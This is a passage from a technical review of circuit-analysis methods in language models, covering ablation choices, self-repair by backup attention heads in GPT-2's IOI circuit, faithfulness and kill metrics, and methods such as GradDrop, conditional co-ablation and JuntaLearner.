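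One possible remedy is to rank heads by denoising. This puts the three name movers in the top three places, but it misses most of the heads that prepare their input. Noising ranks all nine of the circuit's duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads in the top 26, while denoising ranks only one of them that high, head 5.5 in 19th place. These heads help the name movers ignore the repeated name, which is of little use in a run where the name movers have no "Mary" to copy.

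Another remedy is to choose a corrupted prompt closer to the clean one, which makes the interactions smaller. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names in the sentence, the noising and denoising rankings correlated at 0.919, compared with 0.509 when they used three unrelated names. But a swapped sentence still repeats a name, so heads that detect the repetition behave similarly in both runs. All four induction heads drop out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second under noising with unrelated names.

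The rankings also disagree more in some larger models. With three unrelated names, the correlation on the IOI task falls to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

Researchers could instead keep the noising scores and report each head's interaction beside them. The interaction shows how strongly a head's effect depends on the rest of the model, but not which components it depends on. Heads 8.6 and 10.7 both have positive interactions, although 8.6 supports the answer and 10.7 opposes it. Ablating 8.6 shrinks the noising effect of 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62, so the harm 10.7 does depends partly on 8.6.

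### When researchers ablate several components

To find such dependencies, a researcher has to ablate components together. For two components A and B,

loss from ablating both = loss from A + loss from B + cross-interaction

In the first toy model, this is 3 = 0.6 + 0 + 2.4. A positive cross-interaction means each component matters more once the other is removed.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the three name movers together with each of the eight backup heads. With the name movers gone, head 10.2's noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup, and head 11.2 went from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 had almost the same effect with or without the name movers, with cross-interactions of 0.02 or less. These are three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, and they have the negative interaction that Vaidyanathan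 and colleagues associate with backup compensation.

The result for head 10.1 agrees with Ahmad and colleagues, who found no reliable response in that head. The three heads may still write more after the knockout, because a noising effect includes the responses of later components, which can cancel an increase in a head's own contribution.

The same method found overlap among MLP layers. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the score compares the logits of later years with those of earlier ones. Ablating MLP layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Earlier work had described most of these early layers as a chain, with each layer relying on those before it. In a pure chain, this difference, the cross-interaction,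 would be negative, because ablating one layer would already remove some of the effect of ablating the other.

Group scores can still rank components in the wrong order. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the name movers in GPT-2 small with their backups by noising each group as a whole. The backups scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. The name movers scored higher only when the researchers stopped later components from compensating.

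Interactions also affect the reference point for faithfulness, which is the score with everything ablated. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, because those heads then favored the wrong answer.

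### How much faithfulness depends on the ablation

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. The normalized formula, applied to the results in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, gives the same 26 heads a score of (3.68 − 1.44)/3.68, or 61%. The two tests use different replacement values, token positions and formulas, and the circuit's score depends on all three.

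Miller and colleagues identified six choices that together define an ablation. Across seven earlier studies, they found no two with the same combination.

| Choice | Options | IOI test in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons | Heads |
| Part to ablate | A component's whole output (node), one connection (edge), or one path from input to output | Node |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, another prompt's value, random noise | Mean |
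| Token positions | All, or only those outside the circuit's description | Specific positions |
| Direction | Disrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | Disrupt |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

They then varied the test while keeping the published IOI circuit fixed. They also varied the prompts and the averaging method, which are not among the six choices.

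| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower, though not significantly for edges |
| Ablate at every position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher with each increase |
| Put the right name second in the sentence instead of first | Higher |
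| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The last change is in the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 and 2, so the circuit scores 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. A prompt on which the model barely prefers the right name can dominate the second calculation, and Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

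Across prompts, the middle half of faithfulness scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit can match the model on average while doing far too well on some prompts and badly on others. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers report the worst case as well as the average.

The edge result is the most troubling for the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, so ablating the other connections at those positions tests their claim most closely. The median score in that test was well over 100%.

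Self-repair could push an edge-level score above 100%. In the first toy model, suppose the circuit includes the connections from P and B to the output but not the one from P to B. Zeroing the missing connection makes B compute its output as if p were 0, while P still writes 3. B then adds 2.4, which brings the output to 5.4 and the circuit's score to 180%. Miller and colleagues didn't test whether something similar happens among the IOI heads. Omitting a component that lowers the output could also raise the score.

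Scores for other circuits also depend on the ablation method. A circuit in Pythia-2.8B names the sport that an athlete plays, choosing among three sports. When the whole model is mean-ablated, accuracy is about 33%, the same as guessing. Under resample ablation, both the fully ablated model and the circuit score 0%, because the replacement always comes from an athlete in a different sport and so carries a wrong answer. Resample ablation can therefore insert a competing answer as well as remove the right one. The 0% doesn't refute the researchers who found this circuit, because they wanted to locate the recall of facts, not to describe the whole mechanism.

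Sometimes the choice of ablation decides which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that calculates the share of "x" characters in a sequence. They could check the answer because a program called Tracr had compiled the model from known code. One connection in the model carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every sequence. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection looks unnecessary. Three automatic search methods failed to recover the circuit defined by zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues switched to the circuit defined by resample ablation and had every method score connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

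Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. A researcher should use zero ablation if the IOI circuit is meant to include the decision to output some name, and mean ablation if that decision is taken for granted. This explains some disagreements between scores, but a median above 100% on the test that best fits the circuit's description is still a problem.

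### CPR and CMD

Faithfulness also depends on how many components the researcher admits to the circuit. Most automatic methods produce a ranking, and a cut-off turns it into a circuit. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing such methods, avoids a single cut-off by measuring faithfulness at several circuit sizes. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the model's connections. The benchmark has two summary scores:

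- integrated circuit performance ratio: CPR = ∫ f(k) dk, where higher is better
- integrated circuit-model distance: CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, where 0 is best

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, but they treat a faithfulness score above 1 in opposite ways. In the counterweight model, zeroing the counterweight gives {P} a faithfulness of 1.43. At that size, this score contributes more to CPR than a perfect match would, but adds a penalty of 0.43 to CMD.

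*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. It recommends CPR for finding components that make the model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including what works against the right answer.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding components with a negative effect. These methods rank components by the absolute size of their effect, so strong negative components enter the circuit early and lower f. The objection is sound for small circuits that contain a counterweight but not enough of what it opposes. It doesn't apply once both are present. In the toy model, P and the counterweight together score exactly 100%.

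CPR and CMD also share a weakness because both depend entirely on faithfulness. In the toy model with the backup, {P} has a faithfulness of 1, so neither score reflects B's absence.

### Kill and net

Kill, the measurement from *Slaying the Hydra* of how much performance a model loses with the circuit ablated, can reveal the missing backup. With averages taken over held-out prompts,

kill = [Y(intact) − Y(circuit ablated)] / [Y(intact) − Y(all ablated)]

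In the backup model, {P} has a kill of 0.6/3 = 20%, {B} has 0%, and the two together have 100%. A circuit with high faithfulness and low kill is therefore a reason to look for backups. Kill measures how much the model depends on a circuit, so low kill alone doesn't show that the circuit normally contributes little. P makes the entire contribution in the intact model and still scores only 20%. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* reports an equivalent score beside faithfulness, so more than one group follows this practice.

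Kill can exceed 100% for the same reason that faithfulness can. With the IOI figures of 4.75 and 3.68, the 26-head circuit has a kill of 129%, because ablating the other heads as well restores part of the score.

A high kill may also mean that the circuit contains components the model needs for almost everything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore ablate the same circuit on other tasks and subtract the average damage:

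net = min(1, kill on the target task) − average of max(0, kill on each other task)

If a circuit has a kill of 0.9 on its own task, and 0.6 and −0.2 on two others, its net is 0.9 − (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.6. The −0.2 counts as 0 because the lower limit prevents an improvement on one task from offsetting harm to another. The upper limit keeps excessive damage by a circuit from adding to its net.

The two scores can disagree sharply. In Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG, a gradient-based ranking method, matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three of them. Its rankings for different tasks shared many top heads.

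The toy models let us compare what each measurement reveals. The last row describes a circuit that supports the target task but is made of components that other tasks also need.

| Error | Faithfulness and CPR | CMD | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit {P} omits backup B | 100%, no sign of error | No sign of error | 20%, reveals it | At most 20%, reveals it |
| Circuit {B} omits primary P | 80%, weak sign | Small penalty | 0%, reveals it | At most 0%, reveals it |
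| Circuit {P} omits a counterweight, which the researcher zeroes | 143%, rewarded by CPR | Penalty | 100%, no sign of error | No sign of error |
| Circuit consists of general-purpose components | No sign of error | No sign of error | No sign of error | Reveals it |

The way researchers combine faithfulness scores across circuit sizes can also reverse a comparison between two component rankings. For subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared a ranking that recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onward with one that recovered nothing until the circuit held about 1% of the components, and then rose above full recovery. The second ranking scored higher on CPR, 1.01 to 0.94, and slightly better on CMD. They propose a circuit recognition score, which caps faithfulness at 1 and averages over circuit size on a logarithmic scale, so small circuits count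 for more. The first ranking scored higher on this measure, 0.76 to 0.59.

Overshoot can be large enough to determine which method ranks higher. Across twelve combinations of model and task on the benchmark, Matryoshka Attribution had a higher CPR than the discovery method of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, mostly because of scores above 100%. On 1 − CMD, summed over the twelve, Matryoshka Attribution scored 1.0 and the Vaidyanathan method scored 9.1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues have an interest in this comparison, and they acknowledge that their method trains on something close to kill while Matryoshka Attribution trains on something close to faithfulness. Methods tend to do best on the measurement they were built around, so it is better to report more than one.

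### Checks on the ablation itself

All these scores rely on the researcher having ablated the intended component. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found existing code that ablated something else. GPT-2's attention block joins the outputs of its heads into one long list, with a slice for each head, then multiplies the list by an output matrix, which mixes the slices. Zeroing a slice before the multiplication removes one head. The faulty code placed its hook (the instruction that changes an activation while the model runs) after the multiplication, where a slice of the same size contains a mix of every head's output.

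Huang compared the two versions in GPT-2 small on a copying task. Each prompt gave four common words, then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the correct and faulty effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two versions shared none of their top five heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five heads again did not overlap. The faulty results also formed a plausible-looking ranking, so nothing in them would have alerted a researcher to the error.

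The choice of score can also hide real effects. GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly and none of a set of addition problems. No ablation can lower its accuracy on the addition problems, which is already zero. On the copying task, accuracy falls only when the model's top choice changes, so it can miss a large loss of confidence. This matters especially with self-repair, which may leave a loss too small to change the top choice. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which can change in both cases.

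Some heads will come top of any ranking, so even a large effect has to be compared with the effects of other heads. Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on half of the 200 copying prompts and measured them again on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, making the word about a third less likely. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random groups of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 groups drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. None of the random groups reached 0.412.

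The selected heads clearly matter for copying, but they may also matter for many other tasks. To test this, Huang subtracted each head's effect on the addition problems from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 for the selected heads and 0.011 for random groups, and 7.8% of random groups would have a difference at least as large as the selected heads'. In a larger run with 500 examples, the selected heads' difference fell to 0.056, and the share of random groups that would match it rose to 27.4%. The evidence that these heads are specific to copying didn't hold up in GPT-2 small, although it was strong in DistilGPT2.

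Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, and none is an induction head from the IOI circuit, though induction heads are natural candidates for a copying task. Zero ablation may exaggerate the importance of early heads, because everything after them receives an unfamiliar input. Huang didn't repeat the experiment with mean or resample ablation. Redundancy among the induction heads could also have kept their individual scores low. The controls can't detect this, because Huang calculated every group's score by averaging the effects of ablating its heads one at a time. Heads that back one another up could perform the whole task and still score no higher than a random group.

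## How can components that matter only after damage be found?

A backup does little while the primary component is working, so a researcher who ablates components one at a time will usually miss it. To find it, the researcher has to disable the primary component or ablate both together. Recent methods for doing this differ widely in how much the researcher must know in advance.

### An early fix for gradient scores

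Attribution patching (AtP) is a fast way to score components. It uses a gradient to estimate the effect of noising each component:

estimated effect = (corrupted output − clean output) × gradient

A component's gradient is the change in the answer's score per small change in the component's output. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all components. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues proposed using gradient-based estimates to filter components before exact noising. They found two kinds of failure in which the estimates make important components look unimportant.

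One of these failures resembles self-repair. In the earlier toy model, P writes p = 3 and the backup B writes 0.8(3 − p). Raising p by 1 adds 1 to the output directly but takes away 0.8 through B, so the gradient is only 0.2. The estimated drop in output from zeroing P is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, although P supplies the whole output of 3.

GradDrop, the fix from Kramár and colleagues, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. In the pass that blocks B, the gradient for P is 1 and the estimated loss is 3. In their experiments, GradDrop either reduced the number of important components that AtP missed or left it unchanged.

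GradDrop can restore the score of a primary component that a backup hides, but it can't reveal the backup B. B already writes 0 in the intact model, so zeroing it changes nothing and its estimate is 0 in every pass.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for redundancy by treating a circuit as a network of logic gates. Each gate consists of a receiving component and its connections from earlier components, called senders.

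- In an **AND gate**, the receiver responds only if all the senders are active.
- In an **OR gate**, it responds if at least one sender is active.
- In an **ADDER gate**, its response is the sum of what the senders contribute.

Each gate was built in a one-layer transformer with two heads as senders. In the table, x is the sum of what the active heads send, and ReLU(x) equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Each head sends 1, except for one head in the ADDER gate, which sends 1.5.

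| Gate | Receiver's output | Both heads on | One on | Both off | Loss from noising one head | Gain from denoising one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

The last two columns show the pattern Heimersheim and Nanda described. Noising misses the OR gate because the other head is still on, and denoising misses the AND gate because the other head is still off. Both detect the ADDER gate.

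Most automatic circuit searches use noising, and the search method determines which senders of an OR gate they find, if any. ACDC tests connections one after another and permanently removes those that make little difference. It removes the first sender it tests, which makes the other essential, so the order of testing determines which sender stays in the circuit. EdgePruning learns which connections to keep while limiting their number. It keeps only one sender because the circuit needs just one to be faithful, and the starting values determine which. EAP, which applies attribution patching to connections, finds neither sender because it scores each one with the other intact.

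A small faithful circuit therefore needs only one sender from each OR gate, along with every sender from each AND and ADDER gate. But if ablating the circuit is meant to make the behaviour fail, the circuit has to include every sender from each OR gate and only one from each AND gate.

To recover all three kinds of gate, Chen and colleagues run the same search twice, once with noising and once with denoising, and keep the same number of connections in each circuit. They classify a connection as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. To build a single combined circuit, they add each connection's two effects or, for EdgePruning, average the two sets of learned values.

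The classification assumes that the noising and denoising circuits are the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it includes ADDER connections that the smaller denoising circuit leaves out, and the method mislabels them as AND. A denoising circuit that is too large produces false OR gates in the same way.

The combined method was tested in GPT-2 small on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Ablating a combined circuit damaged the model more than ablating a noising circuit of the same size, as expected if the combined circuit contains more of the redundant connections. The gap was largest for EAP. These results are shown only in plots.

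To measure how much the circuits varied between runs, Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair disagreed. For IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, switching from noising to the combined method reduced the average disagreement by 22 connections for ACDC, 90 for EdgePruning and 5 for EAP. This fits the explanation that noising picks arbitrarily among the senders of an OR gate. Overall, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical.

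In the IOI circuit, the OR gates mostly joined heads of the same kind, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while the AND gates mostly joined heads of different kinds. The three name movers fed the output through an ADDER gate. None of the three gate types describes a component that suppresses another, as the name movers do to their backups. Chen and colleagues also don't test whether their method recovers the eight documented backup heads, so their results are better evidence about parallel connections than about backups that respond to damage.

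### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation specifically to find backups. The researcher supplies a set of primary components, and the method looks for components that become more important once that set is gone:

1. Run the intact model and record its output.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and measure how much the output changes.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new output.
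4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and measure the change from the output in step 3.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model:

size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

Here vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the token's probability, and v̄ is the weighted average change. Subtracting the average removes any change that raises all the logits equally. The formula doesn't use the right answer, so the method works on unlabelled prompts.

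In the toy model with P and B, the output is a single number, so the size of an ablation's effect can be measured as the squared change in output. Ablating B alone changes nothing. With P ablated, ablating B lowers the output from 2.4 to 0, so B scores 2.4² − 0 = 5.76. An irrelevant component scores 0, and so does a component that always adds 1, because ablating it changes the output by 1 whether or not P is ablated. The subtraction therefore removes importance that a component had before the damage.

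The proof by Gong and colleagues that intact-model scores can miss a dormant backup rests on a simple example. Suppose the output is

output = q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is gone, and b is the backup's activation, equal to 1. In the intact model, the backup is multiplied by 0, so its gradient and its ablation effect are both 0, just as they are for an irrelevant head with the same activation. The two heads differ only in what would happen if q were 0.

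### How well it finds the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the primary set and the other 141 heads as candidates. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen candidate that isn't one. A random ranking gives 0.5.

| Ranking | Information about the name movers | ROC-AUC |
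|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | None | 0.603 |
| AtP with GradDrop | None | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after the knockout | Which heads to ablate | 0.758 |
| AtP with GradDrop, after the knockout minus before | Which heads to ablate | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Which heads to ablate | 0.941 |
| Direct contribution to the logit difference, after minus before | Which heads to ablate, and the right and wrong answers | 0.971 |

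The gap between 0.941 and 0.665 shows that comparing the two states helps, but co-ablation starts with more information. Gradient scores do almost as well when they use the same comparison. Despite the high ROC-AUC, there are some errors near the top of the list, where researchers would look first. Only four of the eight documented backups are in the top eight, and about six are in the top 20.

The simpler score based on direct contributions reached 0.971, partly because Wang and colleagues had first identified the backups by measuring direct effects after the same knockout. To avoid that circularity, Gong and colleagues also tested the methods on the five weak name-copying heads that they had found without ablating anything. On those heads, co-ablation scored 0.983, the direct-contribution score was 0.985, and ablating heads one at a time scored only 0.444.

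Some measurements of the intact model also identify the IOI backups well. Ranking heads by how closely their output size varies with that of the name movers gives 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the right name gives 0.96. Researchers can therefore recognize these backups before the damage if they know what to look for. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect.

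The choice of primary set matters more than the amount of damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. With these wrong sets, the method averaged about 0.40, worse than chance. An incomplete set did much less harm, and the method still scored 0.94 with a single name mover. Adding heads from outside the circuit to the correct set lowered the score to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four. A short list of likely primary components is therefore safer than a long one.

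Final normalization can make unrelated components appear to respond, so it could have produced some of these scores. But when Gong and colleagues held the divisors of all the model's normalization steps at their values from the intact model, the score rose to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their increase, and the gap between them and other heads widened.

### Does the model depend on the heads it finds?

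A high ranking shows that a head's ablation effect has grown, but not that the head's response produces the repair. Gong and colleagues therefore repeated their freezing test on the eight top-ranked heads, holding them after the knockout at the outputs they had in the intact model. Doing so lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, while freezing the documented backups lowered it by 0.57 and freezing random heads by 0.27.

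A large loss in this test does not prove that the frozen heads are backups. Freezing the top eight heads from AtP with GradDrop produced a loss of 1.36, and none of them was a documented backup. Freezing the heads chosen by the direct-contribution ranking produced a loss of 1.62, and these repeatedly included head 10.7, a negative name mover. Freezing 10.7 keeps it opposing the answer at full strength, so the test also picks up heads of this kind.

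Gong and colleagues next added the selected heads to a circuit that lacked the backups. They measured its incompleteness by comparing how much the model and the circuit lose when the name movers are removed from both:

incompleteness = |model's loss − circuit's loss|

Adding the eight heads found by co-ablation reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding random heads instead gave 0.50, and the documented circuit scored 0.30. Ranking heads only by their effect after the knockout gave the best result, 0.18, although only one of its top eight heads was a documented backup. Incompleteness was measured on a single knockout, and a circuit can match the model's loss under that knockout without containing the right heads.

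A stricter test compared two knockouts prompt by prompt. One removed the name movers and the eight selected heads, and the other removed the name movers and the eight documented backups. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average when co-ablation selected the heads, 1.24 when they were selected at random, and 2.70 when AtP with GradDrop selected them. Gong and colleagues call the co-ablation match close, but 0.99 is large compared with the intact model's logit difference of 2.57 and not far below the random result.

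### Co-ablation in other models

No other model has a documented set of backup heads, so Gong and colleagues used a less direct test in eight models from the Pythia, GPT-Neo, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. The task was to continue random token sequences that repeated once. They used the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and removed them together with ten more heads, selected using the method being tested. They scored each method by dividing the drop in the log-probability of the repeated tokens by the drop when the ten extra heads were chosen at random.

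Removing the heads chosen by co-ablation did more damage than removing randomly chosen heads in all eight models, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22.5 times in Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over model families, the ratio was 6.70 for co-ablation and 6.86 for AtP with GradDrop, a gradient method that doesn't need a primary set. Co-ablation beat removing the next ten induction heads in five of the eight models. These results show that co-ablation finds heads that matter to the task, but not that it finds backups better than a gradient method does.

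Gong and colleagues also ablated each of four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, then froze candidate heads one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the repair. Co-ablation scores correlated positively with this measurement in 11 of 12 experiments, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so the scores are poor predictors of how much an individual head will contribute.

### Pinning and the two rock-throwers

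Vaidyanathan and colleagues approach the problem through the philosophy of causation. In a standard example of what philosophers call preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but removing her throw wouldn't change the outcome, because Billy's rock would then break the bottle.

One solution is to hold fixed something that really happened, namely that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. With that fact fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, and her throw counts as the cause. The fact held fixed is called a witness. In a transformer, the witnesses are downstream components that the researcher pins at their clean values while noising a group of components M. With W for the witnesses, a for the clean prompt and a′ for the corrupted one,

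effect of M = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

In the toy model, the loss from zeroing P rises from 0.6 to 3 when B is pinned at 0. In the IOI circuit, the group scores without pinning were misleading, at 0.74 for the backups and 0.14 for the name movers. Pinning reversed the order, with the name movers scoring 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

Researchers rarely know which components to pin, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the effect over many random choices of which group to noise and which witnesses to use. They call this average the witness-integrated set effect.

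Pinning corrects the primary component's score but doesn't reveal the backup. In the toy model, B still scores 0 when P is intact. Noising random groups reveals B's importance, but only when a group contains both P and B, because B then can't make up for the loss of P.

Pinning can also put the model in a state that no prompt would produce, because a pinned component keeps an output that no longer fits its input. If the researcher noises the name movers and pins the negative name movers, the negative name movers keep suppressing "Mary" at full strength even though much less is promoting it. Part of the rise from 0.14 to 1.16 may therefore come from suppression that would have weakened without pinning. The freezing test of Gong and colleagues has the same weakness.

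### JuntaLearner

Measuring every possible group of heads is impossible in a real model, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a search method, JuntaLearner, to learn which groups are worth testing. Every head starts with the same inclusion score, and each training step works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the inclusion scores and take the k heads with the highest totals as a group. Draw several groups this way.
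2. If the settings call for pinning, choose some of the heads downstream of each group at random and pin them.
3. Noise each group on pairs of prompts and measure the loss.
4. Use the gradient of the average loss to raise the scores of heads that make it larger.

The group size k shrinks during training, from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and 1 in GPT-2 small. Large groups are more likely to contain both a primary component and its backup, and smaller groups help separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be drawn with them. The final ranking is based on the sum of each head's gradients over the whole run, with limits so that one unusual group can't dominate.

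Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested JuntaLearner on all 15 combinations of three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B) and five tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, copying a repeated sequence, and tracking which object is in which box. The table shows average circuit recognition scores for kill, faithfulness and net. These scores give more weight to small circuits.

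| Ranking | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each case | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The scores in the first row are optimistic because the researchers tried between 24 and 76 configurations for each combination and chose the best one separately for each measure. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner performs about as well as noising heads one at a time, even though it was meant to find components that method misses. JuntaLearner's worst net score was better, 0.21 compared with 0.12.

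Those fixed settings don't pin anything. Pinning all the eligible heads lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3, it improved the net score but reduced the kill and faithfulness scores. Shrinking the groups during training improved every score in every model compared with training on single heads throughout. The experiments therefore support testing heads in groups more than they support pinning. Vaidyanathan and colleagues evaluate whole circuits and don't report how well the method ranks the documented backups.

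### What each method needs and costs

| Method | What the researcher supplies | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AtP with GradDrop | Paired prompts and a score for the answer | One backward pass per layer |
| Noising and denoising combined | Paired prompts and a circuit size | About twice the cost of the original search |
| Conditional co-ablation | Prompts and a primary set | Two runs per candidate, plus one |
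| JuntaLearner | Paired prompts, a score for the answer, group sizes and a share of heads to pin | A fixed number of training steps, however many heads the model has |

For the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, co-ablation takes 283 runs in addition to the run on the intact model. With 48 prompts on one GPU, this took about 6 seconds in GPT-2 small and 6 minutes in Llama-3.1-8B. Testing each candidate with each name mover separately takes 567 runs and gives a slightly lower ROC-AUC of 0.927, because it misses responses that depend on losing several name movers at once.

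JuntaLearner saves time mainly in large models. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for noising every head separately. In the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than separate noising. These times aren't directly comparable with those for co-ablation, because the two studies differed in which prompts they used and how many.

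Co-ablation is the most direct way to find backup components, but the researcher must already have a set of primary heads. Gong and colleagues treat finding that set as a separate problem. For a new task, a researcher would have to choose the set by another method, without knowing whether it contained the right heads.

These methods are also hard to check beyond IOI. The recovery scores come from eight heads in one small model, and that list may be incomplete, since heads 11.1 and 11.6 also appear to act as backups.

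## Do small models with known circuits show self-repair?

A testbed with known backups would let researchers check how well a method finds them. But self-repair measurements did not come with Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformers, InterpBench, which trains transformers to follow such programs, OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, or toy models with planted redundancy. Any claim that these models lack self-repair is therefore inferred from how they were built, and that inference is stronger for some of them than for others.

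### Tracr

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that calculates a transformer's weights from a program, without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The compiler turns an operation that acts on each position separately into an MLP layer, and an operation that gathers information from other positions into an attention head.

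Their main example calculates, at each position, what share of the characters so far are "x". An MLP layer first marks every "x" with 1 and every other character with 0. An attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. For the input "xacxa", the two steps give:

| Character | x | a | c | x | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark (MLP layer) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share so far (head) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 |

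The compiled model has two attention layers and two MLP layers, because the architecture alternates between them and starts with attention. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing.

Suppose a researcher zero-ablates the head. Its output at the last position drops from 0.4 to 0, so its direct effect changes by −0.4. Only the idle MLP layer comes after the head, and Tracr models have no normalization, so the model's output also falls by 0.4. Self-repair is −0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.

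Ablating an earlier step can only break the later ones. Another example program sorts a list of numbers. Its first attention and MLP layers work out where each number belongs, and its second attention layer moves it there. Ablating the first step makes the second move the numbers to the wrong places.

These results follow from how the compiler works. It translates each operation independently into its own block and gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream. A component therefore responds to another only if the program connects them, and a backup exists only if the programmer writes one.

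Lindner and colleagues also compressed some compiled models by training a linear map that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. Variables can then overlap, so ablating one head might disturb components that read a different variable. But the researchers froze all the other weights and trained the map to preserve the original computation, so nothing in this training favoured repair.

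### How InterpBench trains its models

Compiled models are poor stand-ins for trained ones, partly because most of their weights are zero. For *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore used gradient descent to train 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. Eighty-five of the circuits come from Tracr programs, and the other is a simplified IOI circuit. Most of the transformers have more heads than their circuit needs, so some heads have no assigned role.

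The training uses resample ablation. The network runs on a base prompt b while one component's output comes from a source prompt s. Training minimizes three losses:

- **Behaviour loss** compares the intact network's output on b with the right answer for b.
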